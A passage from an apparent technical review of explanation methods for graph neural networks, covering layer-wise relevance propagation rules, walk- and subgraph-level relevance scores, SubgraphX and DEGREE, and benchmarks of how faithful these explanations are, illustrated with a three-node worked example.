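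They also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. If part of an image has no effect on the lower layers' output, a faithful map should give it no relevance, whatever the upper layers do. Large activations also tend to stay important when the weights are random. If two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one are at least ten times as large, the weaker group rarely dominates. When the stronger group contributes positively to a neuron, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most a few per cent.

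Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, the network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful explanation should therefore hardly have changed. The same caution applies to the weather model in *GNN-VIEW*, which has direct connections from input to output.

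These are good arguments against using the test to rank methods, but they don't justify pure z-plus. All classes share the same lower layers, so their maps should be somewhat similar. That doesn't explain why the maps for a cat and a dog in one picture should be nearly identical. Binder and colleagues also report that several versions of LRP did better than gradient methods in tests that covered parts of images, but the versions they describe allow negative relevance.

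Clear relevance maps are also weak evidence for a method. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that methods in this family produce maps that align with the input. This would explain why the maps are readable and perform well in tests that cover parts of the input, yet barely change when the model's weights are randomized.

### Mixing rules

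Another reply to the objection is to use a signed rule in some layers and a positive rule in others. A common recipe for image classifiers is LRP-0 in the final dense layers and alpha-beta, often as z-plus, in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested this recipe on two networks. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but mainly by making them stronger or weaker in different regions, while the details within each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has a single dense layer after its averaging step, it did not solve the problem.

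Many graph classifiers also have a small dense network after the readout, so the recipe is easy to apply to them, probably with the same weakness. Another limitation is that a signed rule reveals negative evidence only in the layers where that evidence arises. In the three-node example, all contributions in the second layer are positive, so using LRP-0 there and z-plus in the first layer still gives node 2 a score of 0. Using z-plus in the second layer and LRP-0 in the first gives it −3.

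With LRP-γ, the damping of negative relevance can change gradually from layer to layer. For VGG-16, Schnake and colleagues set γ to 0.5 in the third block, halved it in each later block, and used 0 in the classifier. Binder and colleagues lowered γ from 1 to 0.01 over the convolutional layers and used LRP-0 in the dense ones. Every layer can then pass on negative relevance, with the strongest damping near the input, where noise has built up over the most layers.

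For graph networks, the gamma rule with a moderate γ seems the best default where the architecture allows it. The z-plus rule is reasonable for finding only which nodes support a positive output, but a node with zero relevance may still affect that output. Anyone relying on z-plus should first compute a relevance map for a second class on the same graph, which takes one more backward pass. If the two maps are nearly the same after rescaling, they can't explain why the network preferred one class to the other.

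## Can the scores explain a subgraph?

GNN-LRP scores walks, but Yuan and colleagues' objection to LRP also concerned subgraphs. One way to score a subgraph is to add up the scores of its nodes. Schnake and colleagues do this for the node-based methods they compare with GNN-LRP, their own method. For GNN-LRP, they instead add up the scores of only the walks that stay inside the subgraph in every layer.

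The two sums are easy to compare on the three-node example, using LRP-0:

| Subgraph | Sum of node scores | Sum of walks inside | Output with the other nodes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 9 | 9 | 9 |

For nodes 2 and 3, the sums differ by one walk. Node 2's score of −3 includes −1 from the walk (2, 1, 2), which passes through node 1's hidden neuron and so doesn't exist without node 1. Leaving this walk out raises the sum from 5 to 6, which is also the network's output when node 1 is deleted.

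The objection is therefore half right. Node scores do give a number for a subgraph, but it fits a different question. The 5 estimates the output if node 1 had features of zero and still passed on what it receives from node 2. (Even then the actual output is 6, because node 1's hidden value falls to −1 and ReLU turns it into 0.)

Node scores are more misleading when a group of nodes can't reach the output by itself. Nodes 1 and 3 have scores of 4 and 8, which add up to 12, more than the whole output. Yet both affect the output only through node 2. No walk can stay inside {1, 3} and end at node 2, so the group's walk sum is 0.

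### When deletion gives a different answer

For node 2 alone, the walk sum is −1 but the true output is 0, because node 2's hidden neuron switches off without its neighbours.

A walk sum is computed from the original forward pass, with its active neurons and its entries of Λ. Deleting nodes requires a new forward pass, in which both the active neurons and the entries of Λ can change. Under LRP-0, the subgraph's walk sum equals the output of the new pass if the network has no biases, no ReLU at the remaining nodes switches on or off, and the remaining entries of Λ keep their values. Deletion then only sets some entries of Λ to zero, which removes every term of the polynomial that contains one of them and leaves the terms for walks inside the subgraph.

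Degree normalisation breaks the last condition. With the normalisation of Kipf and Welling, the example's output is about 1.60, and the scores of the walks inside {2, 3} add up to 1.08. Deleting node 1 lowers node 2's degree from 3 to 2. This raises the weight of node 2's self-connection from 1/3 to 1/2 and that of its link to node 3 from 0.41 to 1/2, and the output becomes 1.5. No ReLU switches on or off, so the whole gap between 1.08 and 1.5 comes from the normalisation.

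A readout that averages over nodes has a similar effect. Suppose the example network, without normalisation, averaged the final values of all three nodes. The walks inside {2, 3} would then add up to 12/3 = 4, but deleting node 1 would also reduce the divisor to 2 and give an output of 6.

The scores also depend on the propagation rule. The walks inside {2, 3} add up to 6.18 with γ = 1 and to 6.33 with z-plus. Under these rules, nodes outside a subgraph affect the scores inside it, because their contributions appear in the denominators. If we double node 1's features, the gamma score of the walk (3, 2, 2) rises from 3.64 to 3.73, although node 1 is not on that walk. The walk's LRP-0 score stays at 4.

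Running the network on a subgraph alone takes a single forward pass and shows what it would predict for that subgraph. The walk sum is useful because it describes the prediction for the complete graph, so it doesn't depend on the network's output for a fragment unlike anything in its training data, such as half a molecule.

### Adding up walks without listing them

The computation needed for this sum used to be a serious obstacle, and the survey by Yuan and colleagues lists it among GNN-LRP's weaknesses. A walk through L layers visits L + 1 nodes, so a subgraph S with |S| nodes can contain up to |S|^(L+1) walks. One backward pass can cover all the walks that differ only in their first node, but that still leaves up to |S|^L passes. For five nodes and seven layers, that is 5⁷ = 78,125 passes.

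Xiong and colleagues removed the obstacle in 2022 by comparing walks to paths in a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. (The random path behind the z-plus scores is an example.) The score of a walk through individual neurons and the probability of a path are both products with one factor per layer. The subgraph score then corresponds to the probability that the path never leaves S.

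Shares can be negative, so in general they are not probabilities. That doesn't matter here, because the shortcut needs only the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c). Instead of multiplying out every path and then adding, one can add up the relevance at each node and then continue downwards. This is the sum-product algorithm, a standard tool for Markov chains. For a subgraph it gives the rule

R_ja = Σ_(i in S) Σ_b R_ja←ib

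where R_ja←ib is the usual portion that feature a of node j receives from neuron b of node i. Ordinary LRP sums over all nodes i instead.

For S = {2, 3} in the example, the calculation takes two steps:

1. The output of 9 divides into hidden relevances of 1, 5 and 3. Node 1 is outside S, so we discard its 1 and keep 5 and 3.
2. Node 2's hidden neuron passes −1 to node 2 and 4 to node 3, and we discard the 2 that goes to node 1. Node 3's hidden neuron passes −1 to node 2 and 4 to node 3.

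Node 2 ends with −2 and node 3 with 8, for a total of 6. The denominators still cover the whole graph, because the discarded relevance must not go to the remaining nodes.

Each layer involves at most |S|² pairs of nodes, so the amount of computation grows as L|S|². For five nodes and seven layers, that is at most 175 pairs. The program is also simpler than the one for single walks. Both use masks and detached gradients, but here every layer has the same mask, which is 1 for the nodes in S and 0 for the others. One forward and one backward pass give the score.

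Xiong and colleagues timed both approaches on subgraphs of five nodes, using 50 random graphs from each dataset:

| Dataset | Layers | Listing the walks (ms) | Sum-product rule (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif (artificial graphs) | 3 | 224 | 4.22 |
| BA-2motif | 5 | 6,070 | 6.44 |
| BA-2motif | 7 | 142,000 | 9.81 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 3 | 4,230 | 28.9 |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 3 | 316,000 | 29.9 |
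| REDDIT-BINARY (online discussions) | 5 | failed | 195 |

On BA-2motif, every two extra layers made the old approach 23 to 27 times slower, close to the factor of 5² = 25 expected from the formula. With seven layers, the new rule was more than 14,000 times faster. The old approach failed on the discussion graphs, which average 430 nodes, because it ran out of memory or took more than six minutes. Both approaches compute the same number, so the new rule is just as accurate.

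This makes it fast to score a given subgraph, but searching for the best one still requires shortcuts, because even a graph with 25 nodes has over 33 million subsets of nodes.

### Walks that leave the subgraph

Node 3 is important in the example, since deleting it lowers the output from 9 to 2. But the subgraph {3} alone has a score of 0, because every walk ends at node 2, which is outside it.

Xiong and colleagues argue that an important subgraph S should have two properties. The prediction should stay almost the same if we keep only S, and change drastically if we remove S. The sum over inside walks addresses only the first property, so they also count walks that are partly outside S. If a walk is outside S in k of its L + 1 positions, they multiply its relevance by αᵏ, where α is between 0 and 1. They exclude walks that never touch S.

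For S = {2, 3} and α = 0.5, the inside walks contribute 6 as before. Three walks pass through node 1:

- (1, 1, 2) has two positions outside, so its relevance of 2 counts as 0.5.
- (2, 1, 2) has one position outside, so −1 counts as −0.5.
- (1, 2, 2) has one position outside, so 2 counts as 1.

The total is 7. The choice of α makes a larger difference for node 3 alone:

| α | Score of {3} | Score of {2, 3} |
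|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 |

With α = 0, the score estimates what the output would be if only S remained. With α = 1, it is the full output minus the relevance of the walks that lie completely outside S, so it estimates how much the output would fall if we deleted S. For node 3, this estimate is 7, which is exactly right. Values of α in between mix the two estimates and are harder to interpret.

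The discounted score needs two backward passes. The first multiplies the relevance at nodes outside S by α in every layer instead of discarding it. The second computes the total relevance of the walks that never touch S. The program then multiplies this total by α^(L+1) and subtracts it from the result of the first pass.

Unlike node scores, subgraph scores need not add up to the output. If we split the example into {1} and {2, 3}, the two scores add up to 6 with α = 0, which leaves out walks that visit both parts, and to 12 with α = 1, which counts those walks once for each part.

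To test whether a positive α helps, Xiong and colleagues used the scores to rank the nodes of each graph by importance. On BA-2motif, where a known five-node pattern determines the class, α close to 0 worked best. They had expected this, because the nodes outside the pattern are random and carry no useful information.

MUTAG and Graph-SST2 have no known answer, so they measured how quickly the output rose as they added nodes in the chosen order, and how little it changed as they removed nodes. An α above 0 often gave better results in both tasks. The improvement when adding nodes is more surprising, because that task seems to match α = 0. With the best α for each method, their method beat three simpler ones in six of eight comparisons.

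However, they picked the best α after seeing the results and left a procedure for choosing it to future work. Someone with a new dataset can't know in advance whether, for example, 0.3 is better than 0. Without data for tuning, it seems safer to use α = 0 or α = 1, depending on the question.

### Joint effects within a group

A subgraph score combines what nodes contribute separately with what they contribute together. Xiong and colleagues isolate the joint part by subtracting the scores of smaller groups. For nodes 2 and 3 this gives 6 − (−1) − 0 = 7, the total relevance of the three walks that visit both nodes and no others. For three groups, the joint part is the score of all three together, minus the scores of the three pairs, plus the three single scores. The single scores are added back because subtracting the pair scores removes each of them twice.

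They applied this to a molecule that their network classified as mutagenic, meaning it causes genetic mutations. When they grouped the atoms by element, carbon and nitrogen had a strong joint contribution, and so did nitrogen and oxygen. This fits known chemistry, in which an NO₂ group attached to an aromatic ring is a warning sign, although its atoms are harmless separately. Node scores would have to divide this joint effect among individual atoms.

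Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, build logical queries from such joint terms. They divide the prediction into one term for every subset of the inputs. The relevance of a query such as "A and not B" is the sum of the terms for all subsets that contain A but not B. In the sentence "That was not bad", ordinary LRP gives high scores to both "not" and "bad". The queries show that the two words are relevant together, but that each has little relevance without the other.

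The terms can come from walk scores or from changing the input and running the network again. In the three-node example, these two sources give different results (subsets without node 2 have a term of 0 in both):

| Subset | From walks | From deletion |
|---|---|---|
| {2} | −1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 7 | 6 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 9 |

No walk visits all three nodes, so the walks show no joint effect of the three. Deleting nodes reveals a joint effect, which comes from ReLU. Node 2's features can lower the output only while a neighbour keeps a hidden neuron active, and they lower it by the same amount whether one or both neighbours are present. When a network has strong interactions of this kind, walk scores will miss some of them.

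In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) extended these sums to any set of neurons in any layers. They divide all walk scores by the output, so that the total is 1, and use terms from probability. A subgraph score is then the joint relevance of the same nodes in every layer. One can also compute a conditional relevance. For example, the fraction of node 3's relevance that passes through node 2's hidden neuron is 4/8, or one half.

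The analogy is limited because relevance can be negative. Node 1's hidden neuron has a relevance of 1, the sum of two walk scores, 2 and −1. The conditional relevances of its two sources are therefore 200% and −100%, which can't be read as ordinary proportions. The experiments in this work use the image classifier VGG-16, so they don't show how helpful the new quantities are for graphs.

### Finding the most relevant walks

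Adding up the scores of walks is the right approach when the subgraph is known in advance. Often the subgraph is unknown, and the aim is to find the walks that mattered most. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, presented in 2023 by some of the same researchers, addresses this problem.

They again start from the Markov chain, where the most probable path can be found quickly. The max-product algorithm extends paths from the output one layer at a time and keeps only the most probable path to each neuron. This works because a less probable path to a neuron can't overtake a more probable one if both continue in the same way.

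This reasoning no longer holds when shares can be negative, because multiplying by a negative number turns the smallest value into the largest. The method therefore searches for the walks with the largest absolute relevance and discards the negative ones afterwards. To find the second-best walk, it groups all other walks by the first layer in which they depart from the best one, searches each group, and takes the best walk found across the groups. Repeating this produces a list of any length.

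The search is exact for walks through individual neurons but only approximate for walks through nodes, because a node walk's relevance is the sum over all the routes through its nodes' neurons. A walk with three routes that each have a relevance of 2 should rank above a walk with a single route that has a relevance of 5, but a search that keeps only the best route would pick the second walk. Summing over the neurons before choosing a node doesn't fully solve the problem, because the best choice in one layer depends on how the chosen node's neurons will divide their relevance further down.

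The approximate search makes each choice as if all neurons in a node passed relevance down in the same proportions. The researchers checked it against a complete search on ten graphs from each of four datasets. It was generally accurate for the gamma rule with γ of at least 0.2, but poor for LRP-0. A larger γ probably helps by making the neurons' proportions more alike. The same tendency can make explanations insensitive to the class when z-plus is used in deep networks.

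A larger test used a simulated epidemic. In each of 100 scenarios, 1,000 people had directed contacts, 2% were infected at the start, and each infected person passed the disease to each contact with a probability of 0.6 per step. A four-layer network learned to predict who would be infected after four steps. Its accuracy was 82.5%, compared with the 83.1% possible with perfect knowledge of the rules. The true infection chain was among the five highest-scoring walks in 94% of cases. Chains assembled from the highest-scoring edges did clearly worse.

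Finding the best walk in these graphs took 0.14 seconds, and finding the best 1,000 took 86 seconds. The researchers estimate that scoring every walk would take more than 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

The approximation has no theoretical guarantee, and a top-ten list of positive walks leaves out evidence against the prediction. For one non-mutagenic molecule, the complete set of walks also showed a part that counted against the prediction. The list is good for finding a chain of infection, but a subgraph score is better when the relevance is spread over many similar walks.

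### Rerunning the network: SubgraphX and DEGREE

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, a method that searches for a subgraph and scores it. SubgraphX uses no relevance propagation and needs only the network's inputs and outputs. Its tree search starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time, concentrating on promising removals. It considers only connected subgraphs, which are easier to interpret.

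The score is a Shapley value, which in game theory is a player's share of a payoff. The subgraph is one player, and each other nearby node is a separate player. The program samples combinations of the other players and measures how much the output rises when the subgraph joins each one. To leave a node out, it sets the node's features to zero and reruns the network, but keeps the node and its edges. ReLUs can therefore switch on or off, while the degrees and the normalised adjacency matrix stay the same.

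In the three-node example, the only player besides {2, 3} is node 1. The method never sets node 2's features to zero, because the prediction is about node 2. The subgraph raises the output from 0 to 6 when node 1 is absent and from 2 to 9 when it is present, so its Shapley value is the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5. Like a discounted walk sum, this value combines the subgraph's effect on its own with the drop in output when it is removed from the full graph.

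Rerunning the model this many times is slow. On 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms, SubgraphX needed 77.8 seconds per molecule with 100 sampled combinations for each score. Checking every combination took more than 10 hours. These times include the search for a subgraph, so they can't be compared directly with the milliseconds the sum-product rule needs for one given subgraph.

A third approach is *DEGREE* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023). *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) lists it beside GNN-LRP as a decomposition method, but DEGREE works forwards through the network. It splits every value in the network into a target portion, which comes from the chosen nodes, and a background portion, which comes from the rest. Graph layers act on the two portions separately and divide any bias between them according to their sizes. At a ReLU,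 the target portion t becomes ReLU(t), and the background portion becomes the rest of the neuron's output.

For the target {2, 3}, the target portions of the three hidden values are 0, 3 and 3, which give a score of 6. The background receives the other 3.

In a graph convolutional network without biases or max pooling, DEGREE's score for a subgraph equals the network's output when all other nodes' features are set to zero, because the target portion goes through the same calculation in both cases. With biases, the two results differ, because DEGREE divides each bias between the two portions while a rerun applies all of it. Setting features to zero perturbs the input, and Feng and colleagues present DEGREE as an alternative to methods that do this, which they criticise for creating unnatural graphs.

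Because ReLU acts on the target first, the result also depends on which group is the target. Node 1 gets a background portion of 3 when {2, 3} is the target, but a score of 4 when node 1 is the target. The scores of the two groups add up to 10, although the output is 9. Feng and colleagues regard this lack of additivity as an advantage because it lets the method detect interactions.

DEGREE finds subgraphs by starting with single nodes and gradually merging those that most change each other's scores. In one mutagenic molecule, the NO₂ group alone had a moderately positive score and the carbon ring a negative one, but the two together had a strongly positive score.

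## Do the scores show what the network uses?

Node scores, walk sums and SubgraphX can give different numbers for the same subgraph because they measure slightly different things. But someone who sees a high score usually wants to know whether the prediction depended on that part of the graph. Researchers call an explanation faithful if its scores reflect what the network uses.

Any three numbers that add up to 9 conserve relevance in the three-node example, so conservation doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Testing an explanation therefore requires comparing its scores with something else.

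### Two kinds of test

One kind of test deletes nodes from the graph, starting with the highest-scoring, and reruns the network. It checks whether the output falls faster than it does when deleting nodes in random order. The test can also run in reverse, adding nodes to an empty graph. Schwarzenberg and colleagues deleted edges in this way, and Xiong and colleagues used both versions to choose α.

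These tests need no known answer because they check the scores against the network's own output. They can show that one ranking predicts the effect of deletions better than another, but they provide weaker evidence about the size of the scores. They can also miss causes when either one alone is enough to produce the result. For example, if either of a person's two sick neighbours is enough to infect that person, deleting one neighbour changes nothing, yet an explanation that names both is correct.

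The other kind of test uses a task with a known answer, such as a simulated epidemic in which the researchers wrote the infection rules. The network may get the right answer in some other way, so an explanation that misses the true cause may still be faithful to the network. Running several methods on the same network helps. If one of them finds the true nodes every time, the network probably uses those nodes, and the methods that miss them are wrong.

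Many studies use a weaker test, comparing the scores with textbook chemistry or biology. A match is encouraging, but the comparison tests the network and the explanation together.

### When the altered graph is not a valid input

Deletion tests on graphs can produce invalid inputs, as Baldassarre and Azizpour found when removing atoms from molecules. They attribute this to graphs lacking the redundancy of images, where the pixels around a deleted one contain much the same information. The training data may have included nothing like the altered graph, so a large change in the network's output may only mean that the input is strange.

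Moving an atom also causes a problem, because one can't tell which distance changed the prediction. If atom A moves relative to atom B, its distances to other atoms change too, as Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*.

Baldassarre and Azizpour suggest two ways around the problem. One is to use expert knowledge to make only valid changes, as they did by hand for a single molecule. The other, which they did not carry out, is to learn a map on which similar graphs lie close together, so that a tester could move from one valid graph to a valid neighbour.

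Another reply is that comparing methods is fairer than judging one method alone, because the strange fragments affect every ranking. A random order also shows how much the output changes through damage alone. This helps, but a method could still come out ahead because it predicts well how the network treats fragments.

GNNExplainer, a popular alternative to LRP, has an advantage of this kind. It explains a prediction by learning a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that weaken edges or nodes, chosen so that the masked graph still gives the original prediction or a high output. It therefore tunes its scores using the network's output on altered graphs, which is close to what a deletion test measures. Jaume and colleagues object to such tests partly for this reason.

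### Adding and removing nodes

Schnake and colleagues ran the main deletion benchmark for GNN-LRP and called it node-flipping. In the addition task, they start with no nodes and repeatedly add the node that most increases the subgraph's estimated score. In the removal task, they start with the whole graph and repeatedly remove the node whose removal is estimated to change the output least. They estimate scores with the node sums and walk sums described earlier or, for GNNExplainer, by summing the edge scores inside the subgraph. After each step, they run the network on the actual subgraph.

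The three-node example shows how the estimates can lead to different choices. With LRP-0, the node scores 4, −3 and 8 suggest removing node 2 first, since the remaining scores add up to 12, only 3 away from the output of 9. But without node 2 the output is 0. The walk scores suggest removing node 1, which leaves an output of 6. (If node 2 has to stay because the prediction is about it, both methods remove node 1.)

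In the addition task, choosing by node score adds node 3, then 1, then 2, and the outputs are 0, 0 and 9. Choosing by walk score, nodes 1 and 3 tie at the first step. If node 3 is chosen, node 2 is added next, and the outputs are 0, 6 and 9. Because nodes are added one at a time, node 2 looks worst at the first step, although no other node can contribute without it. To reduce this problem, Schnake and colleagues choose by node score instead at regular intervals.

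The result for each task is an average over all the steps. In the addition task it is the average output, so higher is better:

| Network | Node-level LRP | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, convolutional | 2.29 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, isomorphism | 3.60 | 3.92 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Synthetic, spectral | 1.39 | 2.29 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment | 19.58 | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
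| SchNet, energy | 10.39 | 10.47 | 10.41 | 8.00 |
| SchNet, dipole | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16 | 13.18 | 14.04 | – | 7.90 |

In the removal task it is the average change in the output, so lower is better:

| Network | Node-level LRP | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, convolutional | 2.55 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 3.39 |
| Synthetic, isomorphism | 3.20 | 2.85 | 3.05 | 4.89 |
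| Synthetic, spectral | 2.78 | 2.22 | 2.61 | 3.77 |
| Sentiment | 21.16 | 20.12 | 20.37 | 22.89 |
| SchNet, energy | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.43 | 7.97 |
| SchNet, dipole | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | 6.67 | 6.05 | – | 11.47 |

GNN-LRP comes first in 13 of the 14 comparisons, so Schnake and colleagues are almost right to call it "systematically the best method". The exception is adding words to sentences, where GNNExplainer beats it by 20.23 to 20.05. The differences are often small, and the tables don't include margins of error.

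Node scores also do surprisingly well. Depending on the network, node-level LRP achieves 60% to 97% of GNN-LRP's improvement over a random order in the addition task, and 58% to 98% in the removal task.

Unlike plain gradient × input on nodes, GNN-LRP scores walks and can use a more robust propagation rule. The benchmark allows a rough comparison of these two differences because it also includes GNN-GI, which scores walks using gradient × input. When adding nodes, node-level LRP beat GNN-GI on all three synthetic networks and on VGG-16 (13.18 to 12.03 on VGG-16), so the rule mattered more than the walks there. When removing nodes, GNN-GI beat node-level LRP on the synthetic convolutional and spectral networks and on the sentiment network. Gradient × input on nodes did worse than a random order on the spectral network in both tasks.

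The benchmark tests the explanation by comparing each method's estimates with what the network does. But it measures how well a method estimates a subgraph's output, which a sum of walk scores approximates and a sum of node scores does not. A lower result for node-level LRP therefore doesn't mean that its scores misstate how the original output divides among the features.

### Which cells would a pathologist choose?

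LRP did much worse in Jaume and colleagues' comparison, which used their graphs of cell nuclei in breast tissue. The images came from 325 slides, and three pathologists had agreed on a label for each. The classifier's weighted F1 score on the test images was 74.2% for the three classes (benign, atypical and malignant).

The researchers took the 5 to 50 nuclei with the highest scores in each image and, without deleting anything, measured five properties that pathologists use: size, shape, variation in shape, density and chromaticity (which describes the nucleus's texture). For each pair of classes, they then calculated how far apart the distributions of these properties were. By this measure, a good explanation picks out nuclei that look clearly different in, for example, benign and malignant tissue.

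This gave two measures, the separation for the best property and the average over all five. For a third, three pathologists ranked the properties by how useful they are for telling each pair of classes apart, and the researchers correlated these rankings with the separations. The totals over the three pairs of classes are:

| Method | Best separation | Average separation | Agreement with pathologists |
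|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 12.98 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 9.09 | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.01 | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| LRP | 6.07 | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.39 | 3.00 | −0.86 |

(Grad-CAM weights each hidden feature by its average gradient and adds up the weighted activations at each node. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of it. Agreement can range from −3 to 3.)

LRP came last of the four methods on every measure. It beat random selection on the first two, but its agreement with the pathologists was no better than chance. It did fairly well only in the comparison between benign and atypical tissue, where it came second on both separation measures. Its heatmaps were also harder to interpret, with relevance either concentrated on small areas or spread widely.

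These results count against LRP as a tool for pathologists, but they are weak evidence that LRP misrepresented the network. The classifier received visual features from a pre-trained image network and did not have to rely on properties that pathologists can name. If it used something else, a faithful explanation would score badly. The absolute weights in the printed rule are another reason for caution. Rerunning the comparison with the correct z-plus rule and with the gamma rule would show how much of the gap is due to the printed rule.

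### Signals planted in artificial graphs

The artificial graphs of Higgins and colleagues provide a test with known answers. Each node had one feature. The researchers filled the graphs with random noise and then shifted the features of certain nodes up for one class and down for the other. They placed the signal in four ways:

- in a single node
- in a hub and its neighbours, with the neighbours shifted more than the hub
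- in a connected pathway of five nodes
- in a cascade of five nodes, where the signal grows from one node to the next

For each type, they trained a network with three graph layers on part of a set of 300 graphs and explained its predictions for 20 graphs it had not seen. The networks classified every test graph correctly. The table gives the fraction of the total absolute score that each method put on the true nodes, next to the fraction that those nodes make up of the graph:

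| Signal | LRP (epsilon rule) | Integrated gradients | Sensitivity | GNNExplainer | True nodes as a fraction of the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Hub | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.68 | not given |
| Pathway | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Cascade | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

On the pathways and cascades, sensitivity analysis and GNNExplainer did only slightly better than giving every node the same score, but they still usually ranked a true node first. On the pathways, GNNExplainer did so in all 20 graphs and LRP did so in 16.

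The close match between LRP and integrated gradients doesn't independently confirm either method. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling all the features towards zero doesn't change the gradient, so integrated gradients with a baseline of zero equals gradient × input. LRP-0 also equals gradient × input in such a network. These networks had biases, but the biases apparently made little difference.

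The test may also make LRP and integrated gradients look better than they are, because both multiply by the feature, while sensitivity analysis doesn't. The neighbours of a hub have features of about 2 or −2, while the background noise has an average size of about 0.24. Scoring each node by the size of its feature, without using the network, would therefore also put most of the total on the true nodes. A harder test would include nodes with large features that have no effect on the label.

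Still, this tests the explanation as well as the model, because the labels depend on known nodes and the networks were accurate.

Higgins and colleagues also compared four LRP rules, using newly trained networks. For hubs, pathways and cascades, each method's top-ranked node was a true node in this fraction of graphs:

| Rule | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
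| Gamma | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alpha-beta | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Z-plus | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Gamma also put slightly more of the absolute score on the true nodes than epsilon did, for example 91% against 89% for pathways.

Z-plus probably did badly here because the researchers' implementation replaces negative inputs with zero. In half of the graphs the signal consists of negative features, so the nodes that determine the class can't receive any relevance. This would explain why the success rate was only slightly above one half. A version that kept the positive product of a negative feature and a negative weight might do much better.

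In the single-node task, each of the four rules ranked a true node first in only 27% to 33% of graphs. But the network was right only 80% of the time, so it may not have relied fully on that node. With the earlier, perfectly accurate network, the epsilon rule succeeded in 70% of graphs. The drop shows how much a known-answer test depends on the network having learned the right answer.

Some recent comparisons of explanation methods leave LRP out. Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (*Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, 2025) simulated plant-pollinator networks to test whether explanation methods could identify which environmental features affect those networks. They excluded relevance propagation as harder to interpret because its scores cover the whole neural network, not only the input layer. That isn't a strong reason, since LRP also gives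 scores for the input features. They tested a version of gradient × input, but LRP might not have given the same scores, because their neural network ends in products of node values followed by a sigmoid.

### Known cancer genes

The second half of the study by Higgins and colleagues is the breast cancer test described earlier, which checks whether scores are higher in the neighbourhoods of four cancer genes. A gene's neighbourhood is the gene and the proteins it interacts with directly. The test used 1,109 tumour samples and 113 samples of nearby normal tissue. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 89.7%.

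Enrichment is the average score inside the neighbourhood divided by the average score outside it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen gene from inside the neighbourhood has a higher score than a randomly chosen gene from outside, so 0.5 is chance.

| Gene | LRP: enrichment | LRP: AUC | Integrated gradients: enrichment | Integrated gradients: AUC | Sensitivity: enrichment | Sensitivity: AUC |
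|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 4.4 | 0.26 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| ESR1 | 2.9 | 0.39 | 10.7 | 0.29 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| MYC | 2.5 | 0.37 | 11.2 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| TP53 | 1.6 | 0.38 | 4.8 | 0.27 | 2.2 | 0.59 |

The paper's text gives a range of 1.6 to 2.9 for LRP's enrichment, but this leaves out BRCA1, where the average score was lower inside the neighbourhood than outside. The enrichment for TP53 was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). LRP's AUC was below chance for all four genes, although the text describes it as high. In most of these neighbourhoods, LRP and integrated gradients evidently gave very high scores to a few genes and low scores to the rest. Only sensitivity analysis beat chance on both enrichment and AUC for all four genes. GNNExplainer's enrichment was below 0.3 for every gene.

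Higgins and colleagues describe another pattern, which they compare to the eye of a storm. With integrated gradients, the score was 0 at each of the four cancer genes, highest among their direct neighbours, and lower further away. LRP produced a flatter version of this pattern. They take this as a sign that biological signals are spread over neighbourhoods.

A simpler explanation may be that the network received a 0 for ESR1 and TP53 in every sample, perhaps because their measurements were missing. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between a feature and its baseline, so an average absolute score of exactly 0 suggests that the feature always equalled the baseline. Sensitivity analysis doesn't multiply by the feature, so the high scores it gave both genes are consistent with this explanation. Checking the input data would confirm it or rule it out.

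This half of the study is a fairly weak test of the network and the explanation together. The neighbourhoods contain between 775 and 2,056 genes, and a network can tell tumours from normal tissue without using the genes that cause cancer. Higgins and colleagues themselves call for controls with a similar number of connections and for independent biological tests.

### Interactions between atoms

Esders and colleagues used GNN-LRP to examine whether SchNet and a newer network, PaiNN, had learned basic chemistry from examples of molecules and their properties. They converted the walk scores into non-negative importances that add up to 1. They then measured the strength of the interaction between two atoms as the total importance of the walks that include both.

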